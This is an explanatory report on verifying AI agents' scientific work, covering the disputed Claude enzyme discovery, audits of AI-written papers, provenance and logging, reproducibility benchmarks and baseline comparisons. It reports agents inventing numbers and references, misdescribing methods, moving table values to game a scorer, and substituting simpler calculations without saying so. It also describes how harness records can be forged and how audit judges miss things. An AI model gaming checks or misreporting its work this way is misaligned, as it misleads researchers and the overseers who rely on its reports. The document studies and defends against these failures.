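On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery, and people soon disputed its origin as much as its importance. In the company's biology laboratory, its model Claude searches DNA data and people carry out the experiments. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system, with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

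The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a nearby array of DNA repeats. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The comparison to CRISPR, now the basis of gene-editing medicines, arose because researchers first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat sequence in bacterial DNA.

The search used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, or word fragments, over 21.5 hours, according to Anthropic's technical report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The agents narrowed 200,000 candidates to a few, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. One agent spotted the repeats "by eye", as Constantin (2026) put it in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system,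 and its job is still unknown*.

Biologists already knew of the enzyme, and Anthropic's claim of novelty was about the repeats around it. The researchers had not shown that the enzyme was active and did not know what the system does for the virus, so the known resemblance to CRISPR was only in layout. The biologist Lucas Harrington objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what it does. Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, who had reviewed the write-up for Anthropic, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Both views can be right, because narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is useful scientific work even if most of the biology has yet to be worked out.

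Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different objection. Carl Zimmer describes it in a New York Times story that The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre's team had first come across the enzymes in 2022, nicknamed them "jumbotrons", and known about the repeats for more than a year. They had published none of this, but they regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

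Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first claim doesn't conflict with Mestre's account, which concerns unpublished work. The other two answer the worry about training, but outsiders can't check them.

Mestre said he was stopping all use of Claude despite Anthropic's denial, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*. Hunt (2026) covered the dispute for CNN on October 8 in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

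The announcement combined several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats lie near the enzyme's gene | DNA sequences | Anthropic and Mestre's team both report them |
| Nobody had published the pattern | A documented search of papers and databases | Anthropic knew of no earlier publication |
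| The system resembles CRISPR in function | Laboratory experiments | Function unknown |
| Claude found it with only high-level direction | Prompts, traces and a log of human decisions | Anthropic's own descriptions differ |

A biologist who wants to study ART can start from the first row, regardless of the answer in the last row. The origin of the idea matters for credit and for judging whether ART shows what agents can do unaided. For example, Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, described ART as a major advance because the AI had worked mostly on its own.

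### What the agent had seen

An agent can get an idea from its training data, its prompt, the files in its workspace, stored notes from earlier sessions or a web search. A trace covers most of these sources but not the training data. Mitchener and colleagues faced this difficulty with three Kosmos findings that matched human work. Two of the human results were unpublished or had appeared after the relevant models' training data ended. The third was already public, so a model could have learned it in training even though Kosmos did not open the paper during its run.

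No public evidence shows that Mestre's conversations reached the model that found ART. The model could plausibly have rediscovered it independently, since the enzyme was known and a human team had already noticed the same repeats. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team shared its work. If that model also flagged the repeats, the conversations were not necessary for the discovery. A failure by the older model would prove less, because it might be worse at the task.

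### How far people steered it

Anthropic gave more than one account of the human contribution. In its announcement, the company wrote that its scientists' involvement was limited to "the initial prompt and the lab work". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". In the technical report, the researchers described two phases. The search ran without human intervention and ended with written reports for human reviewers. After that, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", as Bot Mutiny quotes them. The announcement's wording may be accurate for the search, but it leaves out the researchers' direction of the later analysis.

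Even in the search phase, how much the agents discovered themselves depends on the prompt. Agents asked to look for anything unusual in viral DNA would have to make nearly all of the discovery, but a prompt to look for repeats beside reverse transcriptases would already contain most of it. An expert would need the exact prompt, the number of earlier searches and the changes people made between them. The full set of reports that reached the reviewers would also help, because if the reviewers picked ART out of a long list of oddities, that choice was itself a scientific contribution.

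### Which earlier work somebody searched

A claim of novelty should come with a record of the search behind it, including the databases, dates, search terms and closest matches. In this case, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and Amodei mentioned a Stanford team that had found a somewhat similar system. An expert can compare these close matches with ART to judge how much is new.

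No literature search would have turned up the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, but other specialists might have known about it or about related findings. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told The New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." It would have taken little effort to check with a few people who work on these enzymes before announcing a discovery.

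## Audits of AI-written papers against their code and sources

Some agents now write whole papers, with a method section and a bibliography as well as numbers and figures. Specialists who grade such a paper judge whether its statements are true, while auditors check only whether each statement matches the code, data or publication behind it. Auditors don't need a reference answer, so they can audit work on a question that nobody has answered before.

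### Sakana's AI Scientist

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system it said could automate the entire research process for about $15 a paper. Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025) on one problem, reducing the energy use of recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). They supplied a working program, a dataset of film ratings and two starting ideas. The system, running on GPT-4o, added ten more ideas and tried to test all 12.

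Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. It wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper claimed to have found an energy-efficient algorithm because accuracy improved and training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, even though memory use rose. It did not discuss whether the one-second difference was more than noise or how the extra memory use affected the efficiency claim.

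Another experiment was meant to compare four settings of a shortcut for testing models, but the code used the same setting every time, and the system never reran the standard method. The shortcut appeared to beat the standard method. Beel and colleagues call this impossible because the shortcut is designed to save computing and cannot improve performance. The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed these faults.

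The test covered one dataset and an old model, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The faults are still worth studying because a reader of the papers alone would have missed most of them. For example, the shortcut's win looks like a good result to a reader who hasn't checked the code.

### A record for one number

To check a claim like the energy saving, an auditor has to know which run produced each number. Beel and colleagues therefore asked developers to release the agent's prompts, code changes and abandoned runs, together with versioned code and a copy of the software environment. For the AUC of 0.78 in the hospital example, a usable record might look like this:

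| Part of the record | Entry | Problem it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Data version and hash | `stays_v3.csv`, hash `9f2c…71` | Someone edited the table later |
| Code commit | `fit.py`, commit `a41e7c0` | The analysis has changed since |
| Environment | Container `readmit-1.4`, default settings | The result depends on software versions or settings |
| Random seed | 17 | A rerun splits the stays differently |
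| Run log | Run 14 of 20; 1,900 stays kept, 120 ending in death; line 212: "AUC = 0.7812" | The agent invented the number |
| Link from the claim | Last sentence of the report → run 14, line 212 | The number came from another run |

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters a single value. A commit identifies one saved version of the code. A container holds the software the code needs, and a seed makes a rerun repeat the same random choices.

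A physician would learn most from two details in the run log. "Run 14 of 20" suggests that the run was selected after the results were seen, and "120 ending in death" points to the patients whom the analysis wrongly counts as healthy. Without those details, the physician could not detect either problem from the record, even if every hash matched.

Standard formats let software read such records. PROV, from the web-standards body W3C, describes a history as entities, activities and agents. Here the table of stays and the number 0.78 are entities, and run 14 is the activity that used the table and generated the number. An "agent" in PROV is whoever or whatever was responsible, so it can be a person or a program. A related format, Workflow Run RO-Crate, packages a description of a run with its inputs, outputs and code.

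### What checking should cost

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that records of this kind show what a system ran but not which evidence supports a claim. They want each claim to have its own links to evidence, with labels such as "supports" or "contradicts". They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them:

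$$E_{\text{verify}} \ll E_{\text{generate}}.$$

The reviewers may use only the agent's output, its provenance record and the sources it cites. If they have to rerun experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from raw logs, the agent fails the test.

Two of their four measures separate having a source from having a good one:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{claims with a complete path to a source}}{\text{all claims}},\qquad \text{soundness}=\frac{\text{citations whose source supports the claim}}{\text{all citations}}.$$

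If a report makes 20 claims and cites one real paper for each, its coverage is 1. If five of those papers do not support the claims they are cited for, its soundness is 0.75. Kosmos cites a notebook or a paper for every statement, so it would score well on coverage whether or not those citations support its statements. The other two measures are the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports, and the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

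*From Fluent to Verifiable* cites Beel and colleagues for the statement that the AI Scientist claimed better training efficiency despite using 23% more computation and 18% more time. Neither figure is in their paper, which reports that training time fell by one second. The cited paper is real and relevant, so a reviewer would have to read it, rather than just confirm that it exists, to find the error.

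The definition has its own problems. Generating a paper with the AI Scientist cost Beel and colleagues about $6 in model charges, and no expert can check a paper for far less than that. The comparison makes more sense if "effort" means the time people would have spent on the same work, which Beel and colleagues put at 10 to 20 hours for an experienced researcher. The definition's ban on reruns is also too strict for computational results, because a rerun may take only a few minutes of machine time and is the most direct way to check whether the code produces the number. Rasheed and colleagues also apply their measures only to an illustrative question, so how real agents would score is unknown.

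### Google's audit of 75 papers

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google Cloud, May 2026) proposes a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must trace back through a recorded chain to its source. The team audited its own research agent, also called ScientistOne, and four existing ones. Each agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as scheduling database transactions or reducing the cost of moving data between clouds.

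The audit made four checks on each paper:

- **Score.** An AI model found the paper's main score. The auditors then ran the submitted code five times with the official scoring program and compared the results.
- **Rules.** Five AI judges read the code for cheating, such as answers written into the program in advance. A majority had to agree before the paper counted as a violation.
- **References.** Software looked up each bibliography entry in scholarly databases, and an AI model helped with near matches.
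- **Method.** AI judges compared the method section with the code. Missing details were acceptable, but a fundamentally different algorithm was not.

A reported score passed if its difference from the reruns was no larger than

$$\max\left(1\%,\ \frac{3\sigma}{|\bar{s}|}\right),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the rerun scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. If the reruns average 200 with a standard deviation of 2, the tolerance is 3%, so a reported score of 205 passes and 210 fails. One of the five problems includes running time in its score, which varies between machines, so the score check covers only 12 papers per system.

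| System | Scores confirmed | Papers breaking rules | Invented references | Methods matching code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

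Among the four other systems, up to 21% of references were invented, the auditors confirmed as few as 42% of scores, and 20% to 80% of method sections matched the code, depending on the system. DeepScientist was told to look up papers and had tools to do so, but its logs show that it never used them and wrote its references from memory. The two systems with no invented references took theirs from database searches, which suggests a fairly simple remedy. The three references counted as invented for AutoResearchClaw are one real publication, cited under the same wrong title in three papers.

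Several wrong scores had causes that a good provenance record would expose. In four of the seven failures by AI Scientist v2, the paper reported a score from a different version of the program. One paper reported 25.39, although the version the system had selected scored 22.79. In another case, the program tuned itself only under a particular environment setting, and its score fell from 26.26 to 22.34 when the auditors ran it without the tuning. In one AutoResearchClaw case, a scheduling program used no fixed seed, so its score varied by 2–3% between runs.

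An expert might catch some errors from the paper alone. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a problem where scores range from 0 to 1. The paper used an internal measure instead of the official one and compared methods consistently on it, so it made sense to anyone who did not know the official scale.

A score can be reproducible even when the paper misdescribes the method behind it. The auditors reproduced 11 of DeepScientist's 12 scores, but only 5 of its 15 method sections described what the code did. A researcher who built on one of the other ten papers might spend months developing an algorithm that had never produced the result. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score only about 3% above the rerun average, but it described a quick approximation for estimating the cost of a schedule, while its code ran the full simulator every time.

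ScientistOne tries to prevent such gaps as it writes. It first drafts an outline that tags every factual claim with its evidence, such as a log line, score file or reference. Software checks the tags before the system turns the outline into prose, and another check compares the finished draft with the same evidence. In its 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched the log line they cited, and most of the 12 mismatches flagged were false alarms.

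However, values counted as matching if they agreed within 5%. By that standard, the hospital agent's 0.78 would match a logged value of 0.75, even though 0.75 is worse than the hospital's existing score of 0.77. An expert should compare the exact values when small differences matter.

### How far to trust the audit

Google's team built both the audit and the winning system around the same standard, so we would expect the system to do well on the audit. Its clean references are still real, but the comparison is less informative about faults that the standard leaves out.

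The team also had to adapt the other systems to problems they were not designed for. AI Scientist v2 was designed to train machine-learning models, so Meng and colleagues rewrote many of its instructions. They attribute most of its rule violations to this mismatch and advise against comparing it with the others on rule compliance or methods. The method sections of its papers could also describe a different version of the code from the one audited. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs failed when the auditors ran them alone, because they needed helper files from their original folder. This makes the work harder to reproduce, but it doesn't mean that the agent invented the scores.

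The checks that depend on AI judges are less reliable. On one problem, three systems independently moved values between columns of a table to raise the score, and the official program did not detect it. A majority of judges flagged this in AI-Researcher's paper, but only two of five did in DeepScientist's and one of five in ScientistOne's, so neither of those counted as a violation. If all three had counted, each system would have had one violation, and ScientistOne would have lost its lead over AI-Researcher on that check.

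People reviewed every failure the audit found in scores, rules and references, and removed false alarms. They did not systematically check the papers that passed, so the true failure rates are probably higher. For methods, they reviewed only a sample of the judges' verdicts.

The samples are also small. A system whose scores were right only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 12 score checks, assuming the papers are independent. The gap between 14 and 12 matching method sections could easily be due to chance. The reference result is firmer because it rests on 337 lookups.

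ScientistOne's one faulty method section described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was an ordinary routing program that never called a language model. *Science One Framework*, Google's public summary of the work (Meng and Pfister, 2026), uses the same phrase as an example of how the other systems exaggerated. The paper does report this mistake for AI-Researcher too, but the summary doesn't mention that ScientistOne also made it.

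Even a perfect audit would leave the design of a study largely untested. An automated reviewer, also from Google, gave ScientistOne's papers an average of 2.3 out of 4 for soundness and accepted 6 of 15. Across all the systems, its most common criticisms were missing comparisons with published methods and tests that did not measure a complete working system. Tracing a number to its log cannot fix these faults, though the reviewer has blind spots of its own.

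The setting also made auditing easier, because every problem had an official scoring program. A biologist auditing a claim about ageing neurons would have no such program and might need new laboratory work to check the same kind of link.

### Keeping the agent from certifying itself

An agent that can write its own provenance record can invent the evidence along with the claim. DREAMS, a system for running materials simulations, tries to prevent this by letting only tools create results that a report can cite. University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes how this works:

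1. Before running a tool, the agent must state why it chose each setting and which study the run belongs to.
2. The tool's result goes into the record with those reasons, the settings, links to earlier results and a unique reference.
3. The agent must cite such a reference for every number it reports and for the settings that people have marked as important. For those settings, software checks that the source exists and that the values match.
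4. A separate AI judge then decides whether the source makes sense. It should reject a setting that cites a test of some other setting, for example.

A supervisor, another part of the system, also lists in advance the results the report must include, so the agent cannot quietly leave out an inconvenient one.

The judge is needed because an agent could pass an invented number through a calculator tool and get a valid reference for it. The developers tested the judge on 145 cases, of which 83 were fakes. With Claude Fable 5, the judge approved 3 fakes and flagged 1 of the 62 legitimate results. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it approved 1 fake but flagged 10 legitimate results. These rates may be optimistic because the developers wrote the cases and used them to tune the judge's rules. In one run, the judge used about 10% of all the tokens, which suggests that this kind of checking can take far fewer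 tokens than the work being checked.

Anyone who relies on the record also has to trust the software that keeps it. That is usually the harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, and in all of them only the harness wrote the record. One widely used harness lost some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the record showed that they were missing.

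A hash can show that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, but the file may have been wrong from the start. When Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent messages as it wrote its records, the harness's own chain of hashes verified all 28 false records. Careful reading catches only some alterations. An AI reader flagged 49% of the records that the researchers had altered and 5% of the intact ones, while a panel of people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the intact ones.

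A second record, kept where the harness could not write to it, worked much better. Dai and colleagues used it to log the traffic between harness and model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 intact records. In a harder test, the harness reported a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The test's exit code, stored in the outside log, showed the failure in all 11 cases. These were short coding tasks, and the method can show only what happened, not whether it was good science. Still, a laboratory that runs its own agents could keep such a log without understanding anything about the model.

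Other designs separate the checker from the agent. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* combines a log of every action with a verifier that starts in a fresh session and can use a different model. It is meant to catch agents that make up data when a source fails or substitute a simpler method without saying so. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) adds a gate that decides which results to release to users, and the agent cannot override its decision. The paper tests the gate on only two workflows, with artificial faults.

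*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) requires the auditor to come from a different company than the agent. Each side keeps its files where the other cannot change them, every verdict applies to one exact version of the work, and no AI model can overrule a failed automatic check. Dong and Chen tested this on 30 pieces of work containing 43 planted defects. Their own auditing method then revealed that the trial had not been properly blind, and they published corrected results. These show that models from two companies interpreted the same rules differently, but they do not show which was the better auditor.

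## Rerunning and independently rebuilding an agent's analysis

A provenance record can show which run produced a number, but not whether repeating the analysis would give the same number. To check that, a colleague can run the delivered code on a clean machine, give the agent the same task again, or rebuild the analysis from its written method without seeing the code. People call all three "reproducing the result", but they catch different errors.

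| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Run the delivered code again | Invented numbers, missing packages or files, uncontrolled randomness | Every mistake written into the code |
| Give the agent the same task again | Choices that the agent makes differently each time | Mistakes that the agent makes every time |
| Rebuild from the written method | Code that doesn't match the description, and choices missing from the description | Mistakes that are part of the described method |

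Rerunning faulty code can reproduce the same wrong number, as in the hospital example. If the agent redid the analysis from scratch, it might drop the stays that ended in death, and the two results would then disagree. An independent rebuild could also expose the problem, unless the written method called for keeping every stay with a marker value. In that case, a faithful rebuild would repeat the mistake, so the person doing it should be free to object to the method as well as follow it.

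### Running the code on a clean machine

An agent's own workspace is a poor place to test its code, because it may contain packages the agent installed and files from earlier attempts. A better place is a clean machine with only the operating system, the programming language and whatever the agent listed as required. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) tested 300 software projects by three coding agents this way, and 68.3% ran as delivered.

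*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) ran a larger test and told the agents to list every package with its exact version. On the first attempt, 88% of Codex's Python programs ran, compared with 86% of Claude Code's and only 32% of Gemini's. After up to ten rounds of repair, all of them ran. The final success rate doesn't show the early failures, and a repaired program may differ from the one that produced the reported number. Most of the tasks were ordinary software utilities, and neither study covered R, so these rates are only a rough guide to scientific code.

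An expert should also ask to see every change made to get the code running, because the kind of repair matters. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) studied agents that had to get published research code running. Agents that found the cause of a failure and fixed it directly got the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. The gap was the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain it. In one case, an agent could not load a required package, substituted a simplified calculation that skipped the preprocessing, and reported a wrong value.

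### Benchmarks that supply the original code

Those tasks came from *CORE-Bench* (2024), which has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent gets a paper's code and data and must answer questions about the code's output. In 2024, the developers' agent scored 60% on the easiest of three levels. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 26.7% for GPT-5 with the benchmark's harness on the hardest level, where the agent has to work out how to install and run everything.

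Nadgir and colleagues have since reported scores of 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 97.4% for several OpenAI configurations on a corrected set of 39 hard tasks. Newer models explain only part of the increase, since GPT-5 itself scored 84.6% on the corrected set with OpenAI's Codex harness. The team also found that 20 of the original tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing output file. Anyone rerunning an agent's code should therefore delete the old output first.

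Rerunning an analysis has also become fairly quick. In a small trial, five of the paper's authors took 2.1 times as long to reproduce a result without an agent as with one.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench draws on projects already known to be reproducible. A near-perfect score shows that agents can run working code, but not that they would notice when a paper's results don't reproduce. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tests this on 112 social-science papers, some of which don't reproduce. The agent receives the paper, code and data and rates reproducibility from 1 to 4. The best existing agent chose the correct rating 21.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports that a purpose-built agent reached 36.6%. Current models would probably do better, but good scores on CORE-Bench don't show that they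 would.

### Rebuilding published results without the code

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild 48 published analyses in economics and political science. Human reviewers had already confirmed that the original code reproduced the results, so a mismatch could not come from a published number that the code never produced.

For each paper, the agents received the original data, a description of the methods and the results tables with the numbers blanked out. They had to write Python code to fill in the tables without seeing the paper or its code. Another language model had read the paper and written the description, which included regression formulas and data filters but no findings. In early trials that left the results visible, agents often copied them, so Kohler and colleagues searched the logs for web lookups and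 access to forbidden files, and repeated any run in which they found a leak.

A program then compared the tables cell by cell. For regression coefficients, it checked the sign and calculated

$$d=\frac{|b_{\text{rebuilt}}-b_{\text{published}}|}{\text{SE}_{\text{published}}},$$

where $b$ is the coefficient and SE is its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. If $d$ is at most 1.96, the rebuilt coefficient lies within the published 95% confidence interval.

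GPT-5.4 with OpenCode did best of the seven combinations of model and harness. It got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, and over 80% of them fell within the interval. The same model with a different harness got only 75% of the signs right, not far above the 68% from always guessing "positive". These figures exclude missing coefficients. The best combination produced 86% of those requested, so counting the missing ones as failures lowers its share within the interval to about 70%. No combination earned the top grade, which required near-exact agreement, on more than about a fifth of the papers.

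The confidence interval is also a loose tolerance. It allows for differences between samples, but both analyses used the same sample, so a correct rebuild should match almost exactly. If the published coefficient is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10, a rebuilt coefficient of 0.01 gives $d=1.9$ and counts as agreement, even though the effect has almost vanished.

An AI judge attributed the largest share of the mismatches to papers whose method descriptions were incomplete or did not match the code, and the second largest share to the agents. One paper, for example, did not explain which value in the data stood for the Democrats. Claude Code guessed 100, while GPT-5.4 with OpenCode correctly guessed 200.

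The share of mismatches caused by the agents is uncertain. When people checked 53 of the mismatches, they agreed that 49 were real but confirmed the AI judge's view of the cause for only 33 of those. On a separate set of 334 mismatches, replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude as the judge raised the share attributed to agents from 33% to 45%.

An expert checking an agent's work can learn from a failed rebuild. If competent analysts can read a method in two ways and get different answers, the claim depends on a choice that nobody wrote down. Agents' method sections may be worse than those in published papers, since many in Google's audit of 75 AI-written papers did not match the code. Trying a rebuild is inexpensive. In an earlier version of their paper, Kohler and colleagues reported that the best combination averaged $7.54 and 35 minutes per paper.

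### Testing the claim on new data

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on replication rather than reproduction. It uses 39 published claims that human teams had already tested on new data; 20 had held up and 19 had not. The agents did worst at finding suitable data. Nineteen of the 39 claims could be tested with data from the web, and GPT-5 found at least one of the required sources for 12 of these and all of them for 3.

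The benchmark supplies the new data for the later stages, so a failed search doesn't affect them. Given the data and code, GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team on 30 of the 39 claims. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored equally well on running the analyses but matched only 26 verdicts. That gap could be due to chance. Still, both models often ran an analysis successfully and drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-5 agreed with the human teams less often when it had to write the code itself. Both models are now old, so the order of difficulty of the tasks is probably more informative than the scores.

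### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Kohler and colleagues also had two agents rebuild 20 of their papers three times each. The grades were fairly stable, with more than 80% of tables staying within one grade across runs. The coefficients were less stable, with 25–32% differing by more than 1.96 published standard errors between two runs of the same agent.

If one run succeeds with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, then

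$$P(\text{all } k \text{ succeed})=p^k,\qquad P(\text{at least one succeeds})=1-(1-p)^k.$$

If an agent is right 80% of the time, the chance that five runs are all right is about 33% ($0.8^5$), while the chance that at least one is right is over 99.9%. Developers often report the chance of at least one success, called pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that a large gap between pass@k and the single-run rate shows that the agent can find some solutions, but not consistently.

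A high pass@k is of little use to someone who can't tell which run was right, and asking the agent may not help. In repeated CORE-Bench runs, Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. The agents' reported confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Repeated runs of one model don't meet the formula's assumption of independence. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks on a single attempt. If the runs were independent, it would succeed eight times in a row only $0.61^8\approx 2\%$ of the time, but it did so 25% of the time. The likely reason is that the 61% averages over easy tasks, which the model almost always completes, and hard ones, which it almost always fails. Each run starts afresh but uses the same model,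 prompt and data, so a column name that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again.

Agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an agent gets one analysis in ten wrong. If its errors were independent, three runs would all be wrong in one analysis in 1,000. If every error came from something the model always gets wrong, all three would be wrong in one analysis in ten.

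Some errors recur across runs. In Zhang and Branson's study of brain recordings, all six runs, by agents from two companies, made the same mistake about layers recorded together. Peng and colleagues gave 13 agents three attempts at each task in which a failed check should have led them to a different analysis. Eleven did not get all three attempts right on any task. More runs on the same data won't expose a shared mistake, but runs on deliberately altered data sometimes can.

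*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. The overlap was larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A model from another company is therefore a better choice for rebuilding an analysis than the original model, but it isn't fully independent.

### What to ask for

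The agent should deliver an environment that fixes the exact version of every package, preferably as a container that somebody has started on an empty machine. It should also deliver one command that deletes the old output and regenerates every number, table and figure from the original data. The expert has no reason yet to believe any number in the report that the command doesn't regenerate.

The expert should set tolerances before the rerun. With the same data, environment and seed, row counts should match exactly and the AUC should match to every digit reported. The AUC will vary with other seeds, and the agent should report by how much. At the hospital, even a tolerance of 0.01 would be too wide, because that is the marker's entire advantage over the existing score.

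If a result will affect patients or a year of laboratory work, a person or a model from a different developer should rebuild the analysis. They should get the question, the data and its documentation, and the written method, but not the code or the results. It is best to compare the counts before the AUC, since two analyses can both reach 0.78 with different patients. In the hospital example, a difference of 120 stays would suggest that one analysis left out the patients who died.

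## Comparisons with simple baselines

A result can hold up when the analysis is rerun and independently rebuilt, yet still have little value if a much simpler method would have done as well. Even if the hospital agent's AUC of 0.78 contained no errors, it would barely improve on the 0.77 that the existing points score already reaches. Only a comparison with the right baseline can show this, and it is easy to choose the wrong baseline by accident.

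### What makes a baseline fair

A fair baseline uses the same data split and metric as the new method, gets the same tuning effort, and is the method a practitioner would use. If an agent tries 20 versions of its own model but runs the baseline once with default settings, part of any gain comes from the extra tries.

The skill score expresses the result of a comparison as one number:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{model error}}{\text{baseline error}}.$$

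A perfect model has a skill of 1, a model that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. With 1 − AUC as the error, the same marker model on the same patients has a skill of $1-0.22/0.50=0.56$ against guessing, but only $1-0.22/0.23\approx0.04$ against the points score.

Accuracy can mislead even more when one outcome is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hospital stays lead to a readmission. A rule that predicts "no readmission" for everyone is right 95% of the time but misses all 50 readmissions. A model with 95% accuracy makes just as many errors as this rule, so its skill is $1-0.05/0.05=0$, and its accuracy is no evidence that it has learned anything. At 96% accuracy, its skill would be 0.2.

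A model with a skill of zero can still be useful. One that found 25 of the 50 readmissions and raised 25 false alarms would also be 95% accurate, and the hospital might be glad to have it. Accuracy is the wrong metric here because it counts a missed readmission and a false alarm as equally bad. The skill score is useful only if the metric behind it reflects what the hospital cares about.

### The record of human researchers

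Agents learn from published papers and code, so they are likely to pick up the habits of the people who wrote them, including bad ones. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews of errors from 17 fields. Every review reported leakage, with 294 affected papers in total. This count doesn't give a rate, and it is a lower bound because fields use different names for the same errors, which makes the reviews hard to find, and most reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

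Their eight types of leakage fall into three groups:

- **Training and test data mix.** There may be no test set at all, or the same record may appear on both sides. Researchers may also fill in missing values or choose variables using the whole dataset before they split it.
- **The model uses information it shouldn't have.** One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
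- **The test data don't represent the cases the claim is about.** They may come from an earlier period than the training data, or from the same patients. A study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Leakage can also spoil a comparison with a baseline, because a flexible model may exploit the leaked information better than a simple one. Kapoor and Narayanan systematically reviewed research on predicting civil wars and found that leakage undermined every paper claiming that complex machine-learning models vastly outperformed logistic regression, a standard statistical method. These papers had all appeared in top political science journals, and many political scientists believed the claim. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than decades-old logistic regression models.

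A weak baseline can produce the same kind of false advance without any leakage. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 82 articles that compared the speed of a machine-learning method with that of a standard numerical method for solving the equations that describe fluids. Of these, 76 claimed that the machine-learning method was faster. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 articles (79%) had used a weak baseline, because their comparisons broke at least one of two rules.

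One rule is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run faster on a coarser grid, but less accurately. Many articles instead timed the solver at the high accuracy needed to generate training data, then compared it with a much less accurate neural network. The same kind of comparison could make a solver on a coarse grid appear orders of magnitude faster than the same solver on a fine grid. The other rule is to use a numerical method that is efficient for the problem. One article broke this rule by using a two-dimensional program as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem.

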